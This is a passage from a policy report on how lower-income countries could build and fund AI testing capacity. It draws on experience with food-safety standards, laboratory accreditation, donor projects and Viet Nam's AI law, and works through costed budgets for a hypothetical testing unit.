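Eight West African countries have gone further in pooling by sharing one accreditation body, the West African Accreditation System (SOAC), instead of each building its own. UNIDO's *International recognition of the West African Accreditation System* reports that SOAC joined the African and international recognition arrangements for laboratories in May 2022. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), it joined the arrangement for certifiers in 2024. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, proposed the scheme, so its praise is weaker evidence than the approval SOAC had to get from its peers. Each country still needs its own laboratories, or access to someone else's.

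The World Bank recommends sharing quality infrastructure regionally, and the arithmetic for AI looks even better. Suppose ten states each need a central testing function that costs US$2 million a year and a small local team that costs US$0.2 million. In millions of dollars, the yearly bills are:

Separately: 10 × (2 + 0.2) = 22

Together: 2 + (10 × 0.2) = 4

Each state pays US$0.4 million instead of US$2.2 million. This assumes that one central team can do the work of ten, which is true of some tasks but not others. One team can write a testing method, read foreign reports on dangerous capabilities, or track changes to widely used models, and ten states can use the results. But if each state wants three systems tested a year and the team can handle only 12, then 18 of the 30 have to wait.

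It also leaves out the cost of running a joint institution. Suppose nine additional languages cost US$0.3 million each, a secretariat costs US$0.5 million, and each state spends US$0.1 million on representatives, legal advice and travel. The total rises from US$4 million to US$8.2 million. That is still much less than US$22 million, but few poor states would have spent US$2.2 million each. For most of them, the realistic alternative to a shared team is a very small team of their own or no team.

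Some of the governance problems are hard to express in dollars:

- The host country may get faster service and most of the jobs, and the others may then lose interest.
- If two states stop paying their share of the central US$2 million, the other eight each have to find 25 percent more for it or accept less testing.
- Members may disagree about what counts as harm, or about whether to publish a bad result for a company based in one of them.
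- Health records may not be allowed to leave the country, so part of the testing has to happen locally anyway.

Past cooperation among developing countries has had similar problems. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, describe an Indian project that linked African universities and hospitals to Indian ones for remote teaching and medicine. It had moderate success but suffered from delays, bureaucracy and confusion over responsibilities. They also describe Brazilian farming methods that farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to modify because the originals used too much water. A shared AI test would probably need local changes too, even if the countries using it were neighbours.

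Sharma and Munga describe LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model project involving more than 30 institutions. Those that contribute data generally keep control of it and license it for agreed purposes. States could share test questions and confirmed diagnoses on similar terms. For instance, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could build one set of Swahili health questions, and each could add questions about its own clinics and medicines.

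Each state should keep the power to act on test results, because a regional team cannot cancel a health ministry's contract. The agreement should also let a member leave with copies of the questions, methods and records it helped pay for. Otherwise, a state that pooled its testing to avoid depending on foreign institutes could become just as dependent on its neighbours.

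## Taking part in writing the rules

Even if a state pools its testing with its neighbours, other countries may decide what the tests have to measure. In food safety, donors have tried to change this by helping developing countries take part in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets the international standards. But a delegate can attend meetings without influencing the standards, and a country that gets the standard it wanted may still be unable to apply it at home.

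The Commission's July 2026 session shows that a country can take part without having much influence. The law firm Keller and Heckman's *Codex Alimentarius* reports that 119 member countries took part, in Geneva or online. Madagascar wanted vanilla labels to name the country where the beans were harvested. Companies abroad process 80 percent of its beans, so a label that gives only a country of origin could mislead shoppers. The Commission adopted a standard that makes the country of harvest optional, but asked its spice committee to consider how some new principles on origin labels might apply to vanilla, so the objection had a little effect. The United States also failed to get the changes it wanted to other parts of the standard, so Madagascar's defeat doesn't prove that the Commission ignores poor countries.

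At the same session the Commission adopted a standard for large cardamom that Bhutan had proposed. Bhutan, a lower-middle-income country, had received help from the Codex Trust Fund, donors' main attempt to give developing countries a say in food standards.

### The Codex Trust Fund

From 2004 to 2015, FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a first fund that mostly paid for people to attend meetings. FAO reports that the fund supported more than 2,300 participants and trained more than 1,200 people. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* reports that the fund sought US$40 million but received US$18 million, from 15 member states.

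The final evaluation found that the fund had substantially increased participation, according to *Public health round-up* (2015). But the evaluators worked from June 2014 to February 2015 (WHO, 2025), while the fund was still paying, so they could not tell whether countries would keep attending once they had to pay for their own travel.

Later studies of particular committees found that richer countries were still overrepresented. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* found that 134 of 189 Codex members attended the nutrition committee between 2009 and 2019, and that participation was higher among middle- and high-income countries. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* found that high-income countries made up 47.9 percent of country representation in talks on food labelling between 2016 and 2023. Neither figure separates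 out the countries that lost support in 2015, so the effect of ending that support remains unclear. Attendance might have been more unequal without the fund.

Catherine Mulholland, who managed the fund at WHO, thought the remaining barriers were mostly domestic. Many countries had weak national Codex committees, little political support, and officials who did not understand how the process could help them. A second fund began in 2016 to address these problems through multi-year projects. FAO's *Codex Trust Fund* lists 43 projects involving 62 countries.

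The published results are mainly outputs. One part of the second fund had a budget of US$1.3 million and covered 14 countries between 2018 and 2022. For this project, FAO lists procedure manuals, training, new committees, and arrangements for officials from Kenya to mentor those in Burundi. FAO says the project contributed significantly to countries' ability to take part, but does not report how many comments they submitted or how many texts changed as a result.

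The cardamom standard is better evidence because the steps that led to it can be traced. Bhutan, India and Nepal began a joint project under the fund in 2019. At its closing meeting, they realised they could propose a standard for a spice all three export. Bhutan then chaired the drafting group, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. Dechen Wangmo, the Bhutanese official who led the group, says in FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon* that the project gave her country the knowledge and confidence to do this. Much of the work came after the project had ended, so some of the capacity must have lasted.

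One of the fund's organisers had asked Wangmo whether the fund could claim some of the credit, and she was answering that question. Bhutan also had a strong ally in India, which hosts the spice committee. And a standard for large cardamom probably threatened few other countries' interests, whereas Madagascar's proposal would have put new obligations on companies that process and sell vanilla elsewhere.

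Cabo Verde, another country that the fund had helped, argued at the July session that new guidelines on relaxing food labels in emergencies were not ready, and that infant formula should be exempt from any relaxation. WHO's representative had similar concerns, but the Commission adopted the guidelines anyway. Cabo Verde's delegation clearly understood the text and made a sensible argument, which is probably as much as training can achieve, since winning also takes allies.

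The fund depended entirely on donors, who stopped paying enough. It was supposed to run until 2027 on US$3.3 million a year. By September 2025 it could not start new projects and had paused several active ones, as Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reports. Funding cuts also affected the scientists who advise Codex. Their October 2025 meeting was to assess only arsenic, and WHO postponed work on dioxins and veterinary drugs. A country that had learned to submit its own data on contaminants might have had to wait for the scientists to assess them.

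After helping to write the rules, a country still has to apply them at home. FAO presents the first Food Safety Act in the Maldives, an upper-middle-income country, as an achievement of its Trust Fund project. The law may well be useful, but it will make food safer only if inspectors enforce it.

### Kenyan farmers and GlobalGAP

Codex at least gives every member government a seat. GlobalGAP is a private farm standard that many European supermarkets require of their suppliers. When it began in the 1990s, only retailers could join. It started admitting producers and exporters in 2001 and gave them places on its committees. In *Contingent spaces for smallholder participation in GlobalGAP*, Tallontire, Opondo and Nelson asked whether this gave small farmers in Kenya any influence. Between 2008 and 2010 they held more than 60 interviews with exporters, officials, campaigners and others, and 18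 focus groups with 139 farmers whose farms had been through GlobalGAP audits.

Kenyan organisations had tried to shape the standard. In 2005 a working group of exporters, public bodies and donor-funded projects began writing KenyaGAP, a version meant to suit local conditions. GlobalGAP accepted it as equivalent in 2007. No farmers sat in the group, though the exporters' association and consultants claimed to speak for them. One consultant first told the researchers that he represented smallholders, then that he represented the marketing companies that dealt with them.

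Only one of the 139 farmers had heard of KenyaGAP, on the radio. This is partly understandable, because auditors were checking the farmers against GlobalGAP and the work on KenyaGAP had finished a year earlier. But a manager at an export firm who had sat on the technical team didn't know what KenyaGAP entailed either.

The farmers knew the GlobalGAP rules well and said the rules had made pesticide use safer and homes more hygienic. They had few complaints about the technical content, but they wanted to discuss prices, credit, transport, and what happened to rejected vegetables. The standard didn't cover these subjects and the farmers had nowhere else to raise them, so some told their concerns to the drivers who collected the crops.

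In 2007 GlobalGAP and the British and German aid agencies created the post of Smallholder Ambassador. A German consultant held it first, followed by the chief executive of the Kenyan exporters' association. Tallontire and colleagues heard of only one direct exchange, a meeting in early 2010 between seven African farmers and seven supermarket representatives, and they call it largely symbolic.

The people in Kenya who influenced how the standard worked there were mostly exporters and experts. The same could easily happen with AI. A country's delegate to a standards committee may work for a local software firm, or for a consultancy with a foreign client. The World Bank mentions reports that some large technology companies hire local consultancies to shape AI standards in countries where the companies have no offices. Anyone counting national delegations would record such a delegate as participation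 by a developing country.

### Adapt, align, author

In December 2025, the World Bank advised developing countries to adapt international standards to local conditions while capacity is low, align with them as capacity grows, and write new ones as the countries become richer. It reported that low-income countries take part in 7 percent of ISO's active technical committees, which write the standards, while high-income countries take part in 84 percent.

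| Country group | Average delegates sent to ISO meetings each year |
| --- | --- |
| Low-income | 9 |
| Lower-middle-income | 14 |
| Upper-middle-income | 65 |
| Advanced economies | 525 |

More seats alone would not close this gap. The main standards bodies issued more than 7,000 standards in 2024 (World Bank, 2025), and nine people can follow only a handful of them.

The case for adapting rules is that a rule few can meet may do harm. If a dairy standard is so strict that only large factories can comply, small producers go out of business and milk becomes expensive. If inspectors can't enforce it evenly, they may take bribes to ignore violations. China took a better approach to village health care. In 1965 it began training a paramedic for each village in basic care, instead of requiring a full medical education, and in 1984 it introduced professional tests for those who wanted to continue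 as village doctors.

Adapting a standard is risky because local industry may get it weakened, and a weak rule can be hard to strengthen once companies have built their business around it. The World Bank therefore treats departing from an international standard as a last resort, for when firms can't yet be helped to meet it. This advice is sound but rather general, since the companies that would benefit from a weaker rule are also the most likely to say they can't meet the stronger one. The World Bank chose its success stories to illustrate the framework, and they don't show how many countries adapted a standard and then couldn't strengthen it.

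Countries also don't have to follow the slogan's order strictly. The World Bank wants countries at all stages to help write standards in areas where they have expertise. Ethiopia, for example, is writing standards for teff, a local grain, while adapting foreign ones for other products. Bhutan proposed a cardamom standard though it was not a rich country. For AI, a poor country could start with what it knows best, such as how to test a health chatbot in its own languages.

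### When adapting an AI rule protects people

Suppose a foreign law requires the supplier of a health chatbot to keep detailed technical records, manage risks, and have the product assessed before sale. A lower-income country with five qualified testers could adapt these requirements in at least two ways.

The country could drop most of the foreign rule's paperwork but require a test in the languages patients use, publish the result, and reserve the right to suspend the service. This shorter rule may protect local patients better, because the foreign assessment might never have included a question in Swahili. The country could instead keep all the foreign headings and let the supplier declare that it complies, with nobody checking. That version looks closer to the original, but it protects people only from suppliers who admit to a problem.

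The number of systems a law covers also affects how often the regulator can test each one. If a law covers 200 systems and the regulator can test 12 a year, one round takes almost 17 years, and most suppliers will reasonably expect never to be inspected. If the regulator starts with the 24 systems that could do the most harm, it can test each one every two years. The other 176 would still need some cheaper protection, such as a public register and a way for people to complain.

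Adapting a rule should not mean weakening it, and sometimes the adapted rule has to be stricter. The foreign bias test that left out caste would have passed an Indian supplier whose product discriminated against millions of people. A useful check is to name the harm the original rule addresses, then ask which official would notice that harm under the adapted rule and what that official could do about it. If no official would notice it, the country might be better off relying on a foreign certificate and saying openly that it has not checked the product itself.

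The adapted rule should also include a review date. Otherwise a concession meant to last a year or two, such as letting suppliers test their own products, may stay in place until a scandal forces a change.

### Where AI rules are being written

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee on AI standards, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. National standards bodies take part, and India and Kenya are among the participating members. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. One country can rarely block a draft, but the committee has to consider written comments from every member, so a good technical comment can change the text without anyone travelling.

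The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems produce results for use there. A Kenyan firm that wanted to sell AI recruitment software in Germany would have to follow rules that Kenya had no vote on. European standards bodies, where Kenya also has no vote, are writing the technical details. Once the EU formally accepts the resulting standards, companies that follow them are presumed to meet the parts of the law that those standards cover. Kenya's best way to influence the standards is probably through ISO and the IEC, because the European bodies can adopt international standards as their own.

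Other governments could also use the Act as a model, which could save a small ministry a lot of drafting and would give local exporters one set of rules to learn. But the Act relies on regulators, accreditors and qualified assessors, which a government would not get by copying the text.

Lower-income states have better access at the UN, but there is less to decide there. The General Assembly created both the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all governments. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

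| Forum | What it produces | Part played by lower-income states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC committee | Voluntary standards, which laws and contracts can make binding | Some vote and comment, including India and Kenya |
| European standards bodies | Standards that help companies show they comply with the AI Act | No vote, and indirect influence through ISO and the IEC |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on evidence | Some of its experts come from these states, but they don't represent governments |
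| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion, without binding rules | All governments can take part |

No public record seems to show a low-income state changing the text of an AI standard. This is weaker evidence of failure than it may appear, because ISO and the IEC do not normally publish members' comments on drafts. Codex publishes objections in its reports, which show what Madagascar wanted and what it got. A donor who pays for delegates to AI committees could ask them to keep a similar record of each change they propose, whether the committee accepts it, and who at home asked for it.

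In the clearest example of influence by a lower-income state, Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the joint international test of AI agents. The contribution was modest, but it meant that the test included a kind of fraud that Kenyans might face.

### Whether trade rules cover AI

A country that adapts an AI standard may have to defend its version at the WTO. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers products, and it is unclear how much of AI that includes. An X-ray machine with built-in AI is a product. A chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers looks more like a service, which falls under a separate agreement. Software that a hospital downloads is somewhere in between, and WTO members have long disagreed about how to classify such software.

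The EU notified its draft AI Act to other WTO members under the TBT Agreement in 2021. This suggests the EU thought the agreement covered at least part of the law, but governments sometimes notify measures as a precaution. No WTO panel has settled the question.

Whether an AI system counts as a product or a service affects how much freedom a lower-income state has to write its own rules. Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government that makes a mandatory rule for a product must use relevant international standards as a basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If an ISO/IEC standard counts as relevant, the countries that wrote it have helped to shape the laws of countries that took no part. The agreement on services has no equally strong duty to start from international standards, although it does have rules against discrimination and unnecessary burdens.

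Even if the TBT Agreement does apply, poorer countries have some protection. In Article 12.4, members recognise that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. A requirement to test a chatbot in Swahili would also be fairly easy to justify, since an English test can't show whether Swahili answers are safe. The government should apply the same requirement to local and foreign suppliers and record its reasons. Legal uncertainty may still discourage a small trade ministry, particularly if a large supplier threatens to complain. Public bodies' own purchases fall outside the TBT Agreement, so it remains safer to start by putting the requirement in a purchasing contract than by passing a law.

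### Viet Nam's AI law

Viet Nam, then a lower-middle-income country, passed a general law on AI in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets duties according to risk. Suppliers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and must notify the science ministry of any that are high or medium. High-risk systems need an assessment of whether they meet the requirements. A recognised outside body must certify those on a government list before use, while suppliers can assess the rest themselves. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country.

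On paper, this covers much of what a state needs to oversee imported AI. The supplier has to say what it is selling, someone has to check the riskiest products, and officials know whom to call. But each part depends on people with skills that a law can't create. If a supplier calls its X-ray software medium risk, someone at the ministry has to notice and be able to challenge the rating. Outside certification means little until certifiers can test the software on Vietnamese patients' X-rays and an accreditor can tell whether they did it well.

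The law's timetable allows for some of this. Systems already in use got a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance got 18 months, until September 2027. Viet Nam has phased in foreign standards before. According to the World Bank, it turned international accounting rules for governments into a national version and introduced them over several years, starting with particular subjects such as assets. But there were already many accountants, while few people anywhere have experience certifying AI.

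Viet Nam's fish inspectors also show that the state can build a demanding system of checks when exports depend on it. For hospital software, the pressure to build such a system would have to come from the ministry, doctors or the public.

It is too early to say whether the law works. By late 2027, useful evidence would include how many certifiers the government has recognised, how often officials have overruled a supplier's own risk rating, and whether any supplier has had to change or withdraw a product. A long register of notified systems would show only that suppliers had submitted the forms. If every system on it had passed and no rating had changed, it would be more likely that nobody had checked the systems than that they all complied.

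## Paying for testing after aid ends

A law like Viet Nam's creates work for testers and certifiers every year, but donors usually pay for only the first few. STDF projects typically last about three years. Four farming cases show what can happen when aid ends. Project Economics Consulting studied three for its 2024 review, and the fourth is the effort to certify small farmers in Kenya under GlobalGAP.

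### Nine laboratories in Central America

Before 2016, Central American countries often had to send animal samples to the United States for testing, because trading partners had little confidence in the region's own laboratories. STDF's *Regional Project for Accreditation of Tests in Animal Health Diagnostic Laboratories* (2024) evaluates a project of about US$1.1 million to change this. OIRSA, the regional organisation for agricultural health, ran the project until the end of 2022, covering nine laboratories in eight mostly middle-income countries, including the Dominican Republic. The plan was to accredit 21 tests for diseases such as white spot in shrimp and brucellosis in cattle, but the laboratories got 46 accredited. Honduras's national laboratory, founded 40 years earlier, had never had an accredited test before the project.

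The project had planned to hire a consultant to work out how the laboratories would pay for their accreditations after the aid ended. But every country provided a letter promising to include the cost in its national budget, so the managers dropped the study and put its money toward accrediting more tests. The laboratories then had more than twice as many accreditations to maintain as planned, and the letters were their only assurance of funding.

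The letters did not bind later officials. In El Salvador, at least four ministries reportedly changed leaders during the project, and senior officials across the region often didn't know what an accreditation required. Governments reviewed the laboratories' budgets every year and gave them low priority. Laboratories often lacked money for supplies, equipment and the audits that keep an accreditation valid. They also had little evidence of their value to show a finance ministry, because OIRSA had not systematically collected figures linking accredited tests to exports.

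El Salvador had trained only one person for each area of accreditation. When some of these people left, the country lost several of its accreditations for shrimp diseases, though it kept the one for Newcastle disease, a poultry virus. By early 2024 it was trying to have at least two technicians in every area.

Laboratories can also lose accreditation for reasons other than a shortage of money. The regional reference laboratory in Guatemala charged for its tests and received another US$25,000 a year from OIRSA, so it depended less on a government budget than the others did. It went from receiving 200,000 to 300,000 samples a year to receiving 500,000. But it belongs to the University of San Carlos, which political protests closed for a long period in 2022 and 2023. Auditors could not visit, and all the laboratory's accreditations were still suspended in early 2024.

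Most of the 46 accreditations were still in place at the time of the evaluation, although the STDF report does not give the number. The evaluator visited only El Salvador and Guatemala, about a year after the project ended, which is rather early to judge whether the accreditations would last. Producers' associations in both countries had helped buy equipment and supplies, mainly in strong sectors such as poultry.

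The laboratories' network seems to have lasted well. Some countries had no internationally recognised accreditation body, so Guatemala's accreditation office had agreed to audit laboratories abroad. The Guatemalan laboratory remained the region's reference laboratory for swine fever and tested suspicious samples from its neighbours. Laboratories also continued to share knowledge, which costs much less than an audit.

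### Pest-survey software in Asia and the Pacific

From December 2016, Australia's agriculture department helped plant protection agencies record pests with an app called P-Tracker. The agencies were in Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. According to the STDF's *Promoting IT solutions for pest surveillance and reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the project cost US$1.7 million, of which the STDF contributed US$1.0 million.

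STDF's *Demonstrating the Impact on Trade and Regional Plant Protection* (2024) explains why agencies used the P-Tracker app less after the project. The app needed a commercial program, GeoJot+, and the project bought licences for two years. Each agency usually got two iPads, and after those two years a licence cost about 500 Australian dollars (roughly US$330) per device each year. The price kept rising.

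Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, renewed its licence with money from an FAO project. When that project ended, the plant protection agency asked the government for funds, got none, and went back to manual methods for some of its work. Malaysia found enough money for four iPads and their licences until 2025.

Two software licences in each of the eight countries would have cost only about US$5,300 a year in total. The project left about US$180,000 of its STDF grant unspent, largely because the pandemic had stopped travel. That money would have covered the licences for more than 30 years. But a project can't normally pay bills after it closes, and several agencies had no budget of their own for the software.

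More money would not have kept GeoJot+ running for long, because its developer announced in August 2023 that it was discontinuing the app. The Australian department told the agencies in September and offered online training in KoboToolbox, a free alternative, but nobody replied. Over the next few months, officials in Cambodia, Laos and Malaysia still spoke of renewing their licences, apparently unaware that they couldn't.

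Papua New Guinea had already switched to KoboToolbox, and its officials called P-Tracker a useful "stepping stone". The Philippines had written its own free apps. In most countries, trained staff had also taught their colleagues how to survey pests, so the skills remained after the software fell out of use. The data were less secure because some agencies kept them on individual laptops, with no central database.

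### Fruit flies in southern Africa

In September 2008 South Africa temporarily banned fresh fruit from Mozambique, a low-income country where scientists had detected the oriental fruit fly the year before. STDF (2024) reports that one company in central Mozambique lost about US$1.5 million because of quarantine restrictions. Commercial growers therefore had a reason to support a later project that monitored fruit flies in both countries. According to STDF's *Southern Africa* (2025), the partners established six areas free of particular flies and 47 where the flies were scarce. National government and industry provided US$2.17 million of the US$2.9 million budget, or 75 percent, some of it as staff time and other in-kind contributions.

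Project Economics Consulting considered this co-financing essential to the partners' commitment. Monitoring continued after the project ended, and larger growers and their associations paid for most of it. Government contributions were too small, and smaller farmers had trouble paying for pest control. This also put the larger growers at risk, because flies can spread from small farms and households.

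The large growers also depended on officials. Authorities were slow to issue formal notices declaring which areas were free of flies, and importing countries still had to recognise those areas. Until they did, growers paid for monitoring without getting its full benefit.

South African growers were already used to paying for pest control. FreshPlaza's *South Africa cuts Medfly by 73% through sterile insect program* describes a programme that releases sterile male flies so that fewer wild flies breed. Growers have paid a levy towards it since 2003, and in 2009 they and the government agreed to pay half each. Wild Mediterranean fruit fly numbers fell by 73 percent in the treated areas. IPPC's *Public-private partnership saves South Africa's fruit industry from the Mediterranean fruit fly* reports that the country's fruit exports have grown by 83 percent since the partnership began. Some of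 that growth would probably have happened anyway. In most countries, a donor could not count on finding growers this rich and well organised, or on creating such an industry in three years.

### Farm certificates in Kenya

In January 2005, GlobalGAP's European supermarkets began requiring certificates from the farms that supplied them. Donors feared that small farmers in Kenya, then a low-income country, would lose their export market. One donor recalled of late 2004, "All of us were running around, panicking" (Humphrey, *Donor responses to the challenge of GlobalGAP in Kenya*).

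Donors focused on helping farmers, often in groups, get certified. Humphrey argues that they paid too little attention to the cost of running the quality system behind the certificate, which is particularly high for a group. They also neglected the exporters, whom certified groups needed to reach the supermarkets.

Ouma's *Development practice, agrifood standards, and smallholder certification* draws on interviews with farmers, exporters and officials in Kenya in 2007. The farmer groups that donors had helped to certify often no longer existed. Some had lost their exporter or never had a firm link with one, and others had been badly managed or run out of money. Where certification lasted, the exporter usually paid for the audits and upkeep. But a competitor could then buy the certified farmers' crops without sharing the cost.

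In 2007 the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London, published *Small-scale farmers who withdraw from GLOBALGAP*, a survey of 102 farmers in three Kenyan regions who had let their certification lapse or had prepared for it without finishing. A Kenyan company asked them about fifty questions on their businesses, livelihoods and access to the export market, which all of them reached through intermediaries. The survey left out farmers who had kept their certificates, so it can't show how common lapses were, or whether the farmers who stayed certified had better exporters or simply bigger farms.

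### When it makes sense to stop

Farmers who give up a certificate may be making a good decision. Humphrey points out that exporting from small farms may not be a viable business, and that large farms can reduce poverty too. Ouma thinks certification is uneconomic for farms of about 1 to 1.5 hectares or less, and suggests their owners look for buyers in Kenya and neighbouring countries. If donors had kept paying for every audit, more farmers would have stayed certified, but some might have been no better off.

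Papua New Guinea's decision to stop using P-Tracker was also sensible, because its officials kept surveying pests with a free app. But El Salvador's shrimp accreditations lapsed because trained people left, even though nobody had decided that the country no longer needed them.

Lack of financial return is a weaker reason to stop testing AI than to stop certifying crops. A farmer who pays for a certificate also receives the income from it, and so can judge whether it is worth the money. If a health ministry stops testing its chatbot for pregnant women, the ministry saves money but the women bear the risk. A unit could reasonably retire its test for a system that no clinic uses any more, but it should record the reason and get agreement from someone who doesn't benefit from the saving.

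### What could fail in an AI testing unit

The causes of these lapses would probably affect an AI testing unit too, though in different proportions. A laboratory needs chemicals, equipment and audits, while an AI unit would spend most of its money on salaries and smaller amounts on paid access to models and computing power. New test questions are easy to leave out of the budget, because the unit still has a full set when the donor leaves. Two years later, developers may have trained their models on the old questions, and the ministry may have bought systems that the questions don't cover.

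Staff are the most obvious weakness, especially if private companies pay more. If each tester has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, a unit with only one Swahili tester has a 49 percent chance of losing that person within three years. If the unit has two and fills any vacancy before the next year starts, the chance that both leave in the same year is about 12 percent over the same period. The second tester costs another salary but can train a replacement if the first leaves.

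A unit that keeps its questions, answers and grades only in one supplier's testing software might lose them if the supplier closes the product. If the supplier replaces the AI grader the unit uses, this year's failure rates might no longer be comparable with last year's. The unit can reduce both risks by storing everything in ordinary files and repeating part of one test each year without the supplier's tools.

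Free access can create the same dependence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise this concern about the partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation. They welcome the services and public data it will fund, but expect many health, education and farming systems to rely on a single company's model and on benchmarks the same company develops to test them. They worry about what will happen when the subsidised access ends, and recommend investing in open test materials that work with any model. This is sound advice, although somebody still has to be paid to keep those materials up to date.

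An AI unit with weak ties to buyers could end up like the Kenyan groups that had certificates but no exporter. If ministries can sign contracts without the unit's reports, few officials will defend the unit's budget. People in the Central American project thought it should have involved producers and exporters from the beginning. Similarly, the health ministry could help design the AI unit and agree on which purchases it will test.

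**Political change** is harder to guard against. Project Economics Consulting suggests that the STDF could require governments to sign a memorandum on continued support before it releases money. The STDF's secretariat replied that this would create much more legal work. A new minister could probably ignore a memorandum as easily as a letter, so a government's actual payments during the project would be better evidence of its commitment. The unit should also keep copies of its data and test questions at a second institution, in case its host closes, as the Guatemalan university did.

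### A unit that costs US$600,000 a year

Suppose a lower-income country sets up a testing unit with this yearly budget. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Yearly cost (US$) |
| --- | --- |
| Eight staff at an average of US$45,000 | 360,000 |
| Part-time native speakers and doctors, who write questions and grade answers | 90,000 |
| Interface fees | 30,000 |
| Rented computing power | 40,000 |
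| Testing software and data storage | 20,000 |
| Office, travel, legal advice and outside review | 60,000 |
| **Total** | **600,000** |

Donors pay all of the unit's costs for the first three years, a total of US$1.8 million. In year four the unit has only US$250,000 from the national budget, which leaves a gap of US$350,000.

Even if interface fees, computing and software, which cost US$90,000 in total, became free, the unit would still be US$260,000 short. It would have to cut staff. With four people instead of eight, it would have US$70,000 for everything else, which used to cost US$240,000. It might then have one person for each skill, as El Salvador did.

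The gap could be larger. If costs rose by 5 percent a year, the year-four bill would be about US$695,000 and the gap US$445,000. Interface fees are often charged in dollars, so a fall in the local currency would make them more expensive for a government that collects taxes in that currency.

Donors could spread the same US$1.8 million over five years instead:

| Year | Donors pay (US$) | The country pays (US$) |
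| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

If the country still had only US$250,000 in year four, the gap would be US$150,000 instead of US$350,000. This plan adds no money overall, because the country has to pay US$300,000 in years two and three that donors would otherwise have covered. Its main advantage is testing the government's promise early. If the government hasn't paid its US$100,000 by the end of year two, the donors find out while they still have US$700,000 left. They can then shrink the unit, look for another source of income, or stop.

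But five years is a long time to rely on a donor. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is reducing its aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027. Cuts have already forced the Codex Trust Fund to pause food standards projects.

Even long-established programmes can lose their funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite the Demographic and Health Surveys, which produced comparable health data for some ninety countries, as an example of what AI funders could build. USAID had paid for the surveys since 1984, but that funding ended in 2025. An AI unit could ask its donors to put six months' costs, US$300,000 in this example, in an account from which they can't withdraw money. That would give the unit some time to find other funding if a donor left suddenly.

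### Four ways to fill the gap

Each of these sources could in principle provide the missing US$350,000 a year, but each would also give somebody influence over the unit.

| Source | What it would take | Who might gain influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget line | An extra US$350,000 in the national budget | The government whose systems the unit tests |
| Procurement levy | 1 percent of US$35 million in public AI contracts | The ministries that buy the most AI |
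| Testing fees | 12 tests at about US$29,200 each, or 24 at US$14,600 | Suppliers |
| Regional dues | US$35,000 from each of ten states | The host and the largest contributors |

Those who pay for testing can influence what gets tested without any corruption. When larger growers paid for most of the fruit fly monitoring, small farms and households remained a weak point. An AI unit that depended on fees from banks might gradually spend more time testing credit scoring and less time testing a welfare system whose users can't pay.

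**A budget line** is the simplest source of funding, and governments that spend heavily on AI can probably afford one. Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half of 1 percent of it is for oversight and governance. That is at most about US$21 million, which would run the hypothetical unit for 35 years. Brazilian regulators may also spend on AI from their own budgets, and the plan's figures may not include that spending.

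The percentage is less useful for comparing countries of different sizes. A low-income country that spent US$10 million a year on AI would have to use 6 percent of it to pay for a unit of only eight staff, a much larger share than Brazil devotes to oversight.

A government can cut the unit's budget line after an embarrassing report. A law guaranteeing the unit's funding for several years would make such a cut harder, as would having parliament approve the unit's budget separately from those of the ministries it tests. Neither measure would help much in a severe budget crisis.

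**A procurement levy** would fund testing from the purchases that need it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard similarly want each system's deployment budget to include money for independent evaluation. But a small state may not buy enough AI to raise the money it needs. If its contracts came to US$5 million a year, a 1 percent levy would raise only US$50,000, and it would need a 7 percent levy to fill the gap. Ministries could also avoid the levy by describing an AI system as ordinary software. Systems that donors or companies provided free would raise nothing, although they might need just as much testing.

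The levy would also give the unit a reason to want more AI contracts, and perhaps to judge large ones less strictly. Paying the money into a general fund that gives the unit a fixed amount each year would weaken this incentive and help the unit through years with few purchases.

With **testing fees**, the supplier pays, as exporters often do for food tests. Suppliers may then look for the most lenient tester, as at least one Ugandan fish company seems to have done. The ministry should therefore choose the tester, and the supplier should pay in advance, whatever the result. If the unit earns a full fee for each retest, it gains financially whenever a product fails. High fees could also drive out local start-ups, so they might pay a lower rate based on their sales.

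**Regional dues** suit work that several states can share, such as writing test questions in a common language. OIRSA gets part of its US$40 million annual budget from its members, and it sometimes used its own money to keep laboratories accredited when governments did not pay. A regional body can therefore cover a short gap in a government's funding, but only if most members keep paying their dues. The largest contributors may also want their own languages and systems tested first, so members should agree in advance how much testing each one gets.

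Several sources of income would be safer than one. Fixed costs, mainly salaries, should be paid from the most reliable source. Suppose the government raises its contribution from US$250,000 to US$400,000, which covers all eight salaries. A levy brings in US$100,000, fees bring in US$60,000, and neighbouring states pay US$40,000 to use the unit's Swahili questions. If the fees stopped, the unit would lose a tenth of its income and have to do fewer tests, but it could keep its staff.
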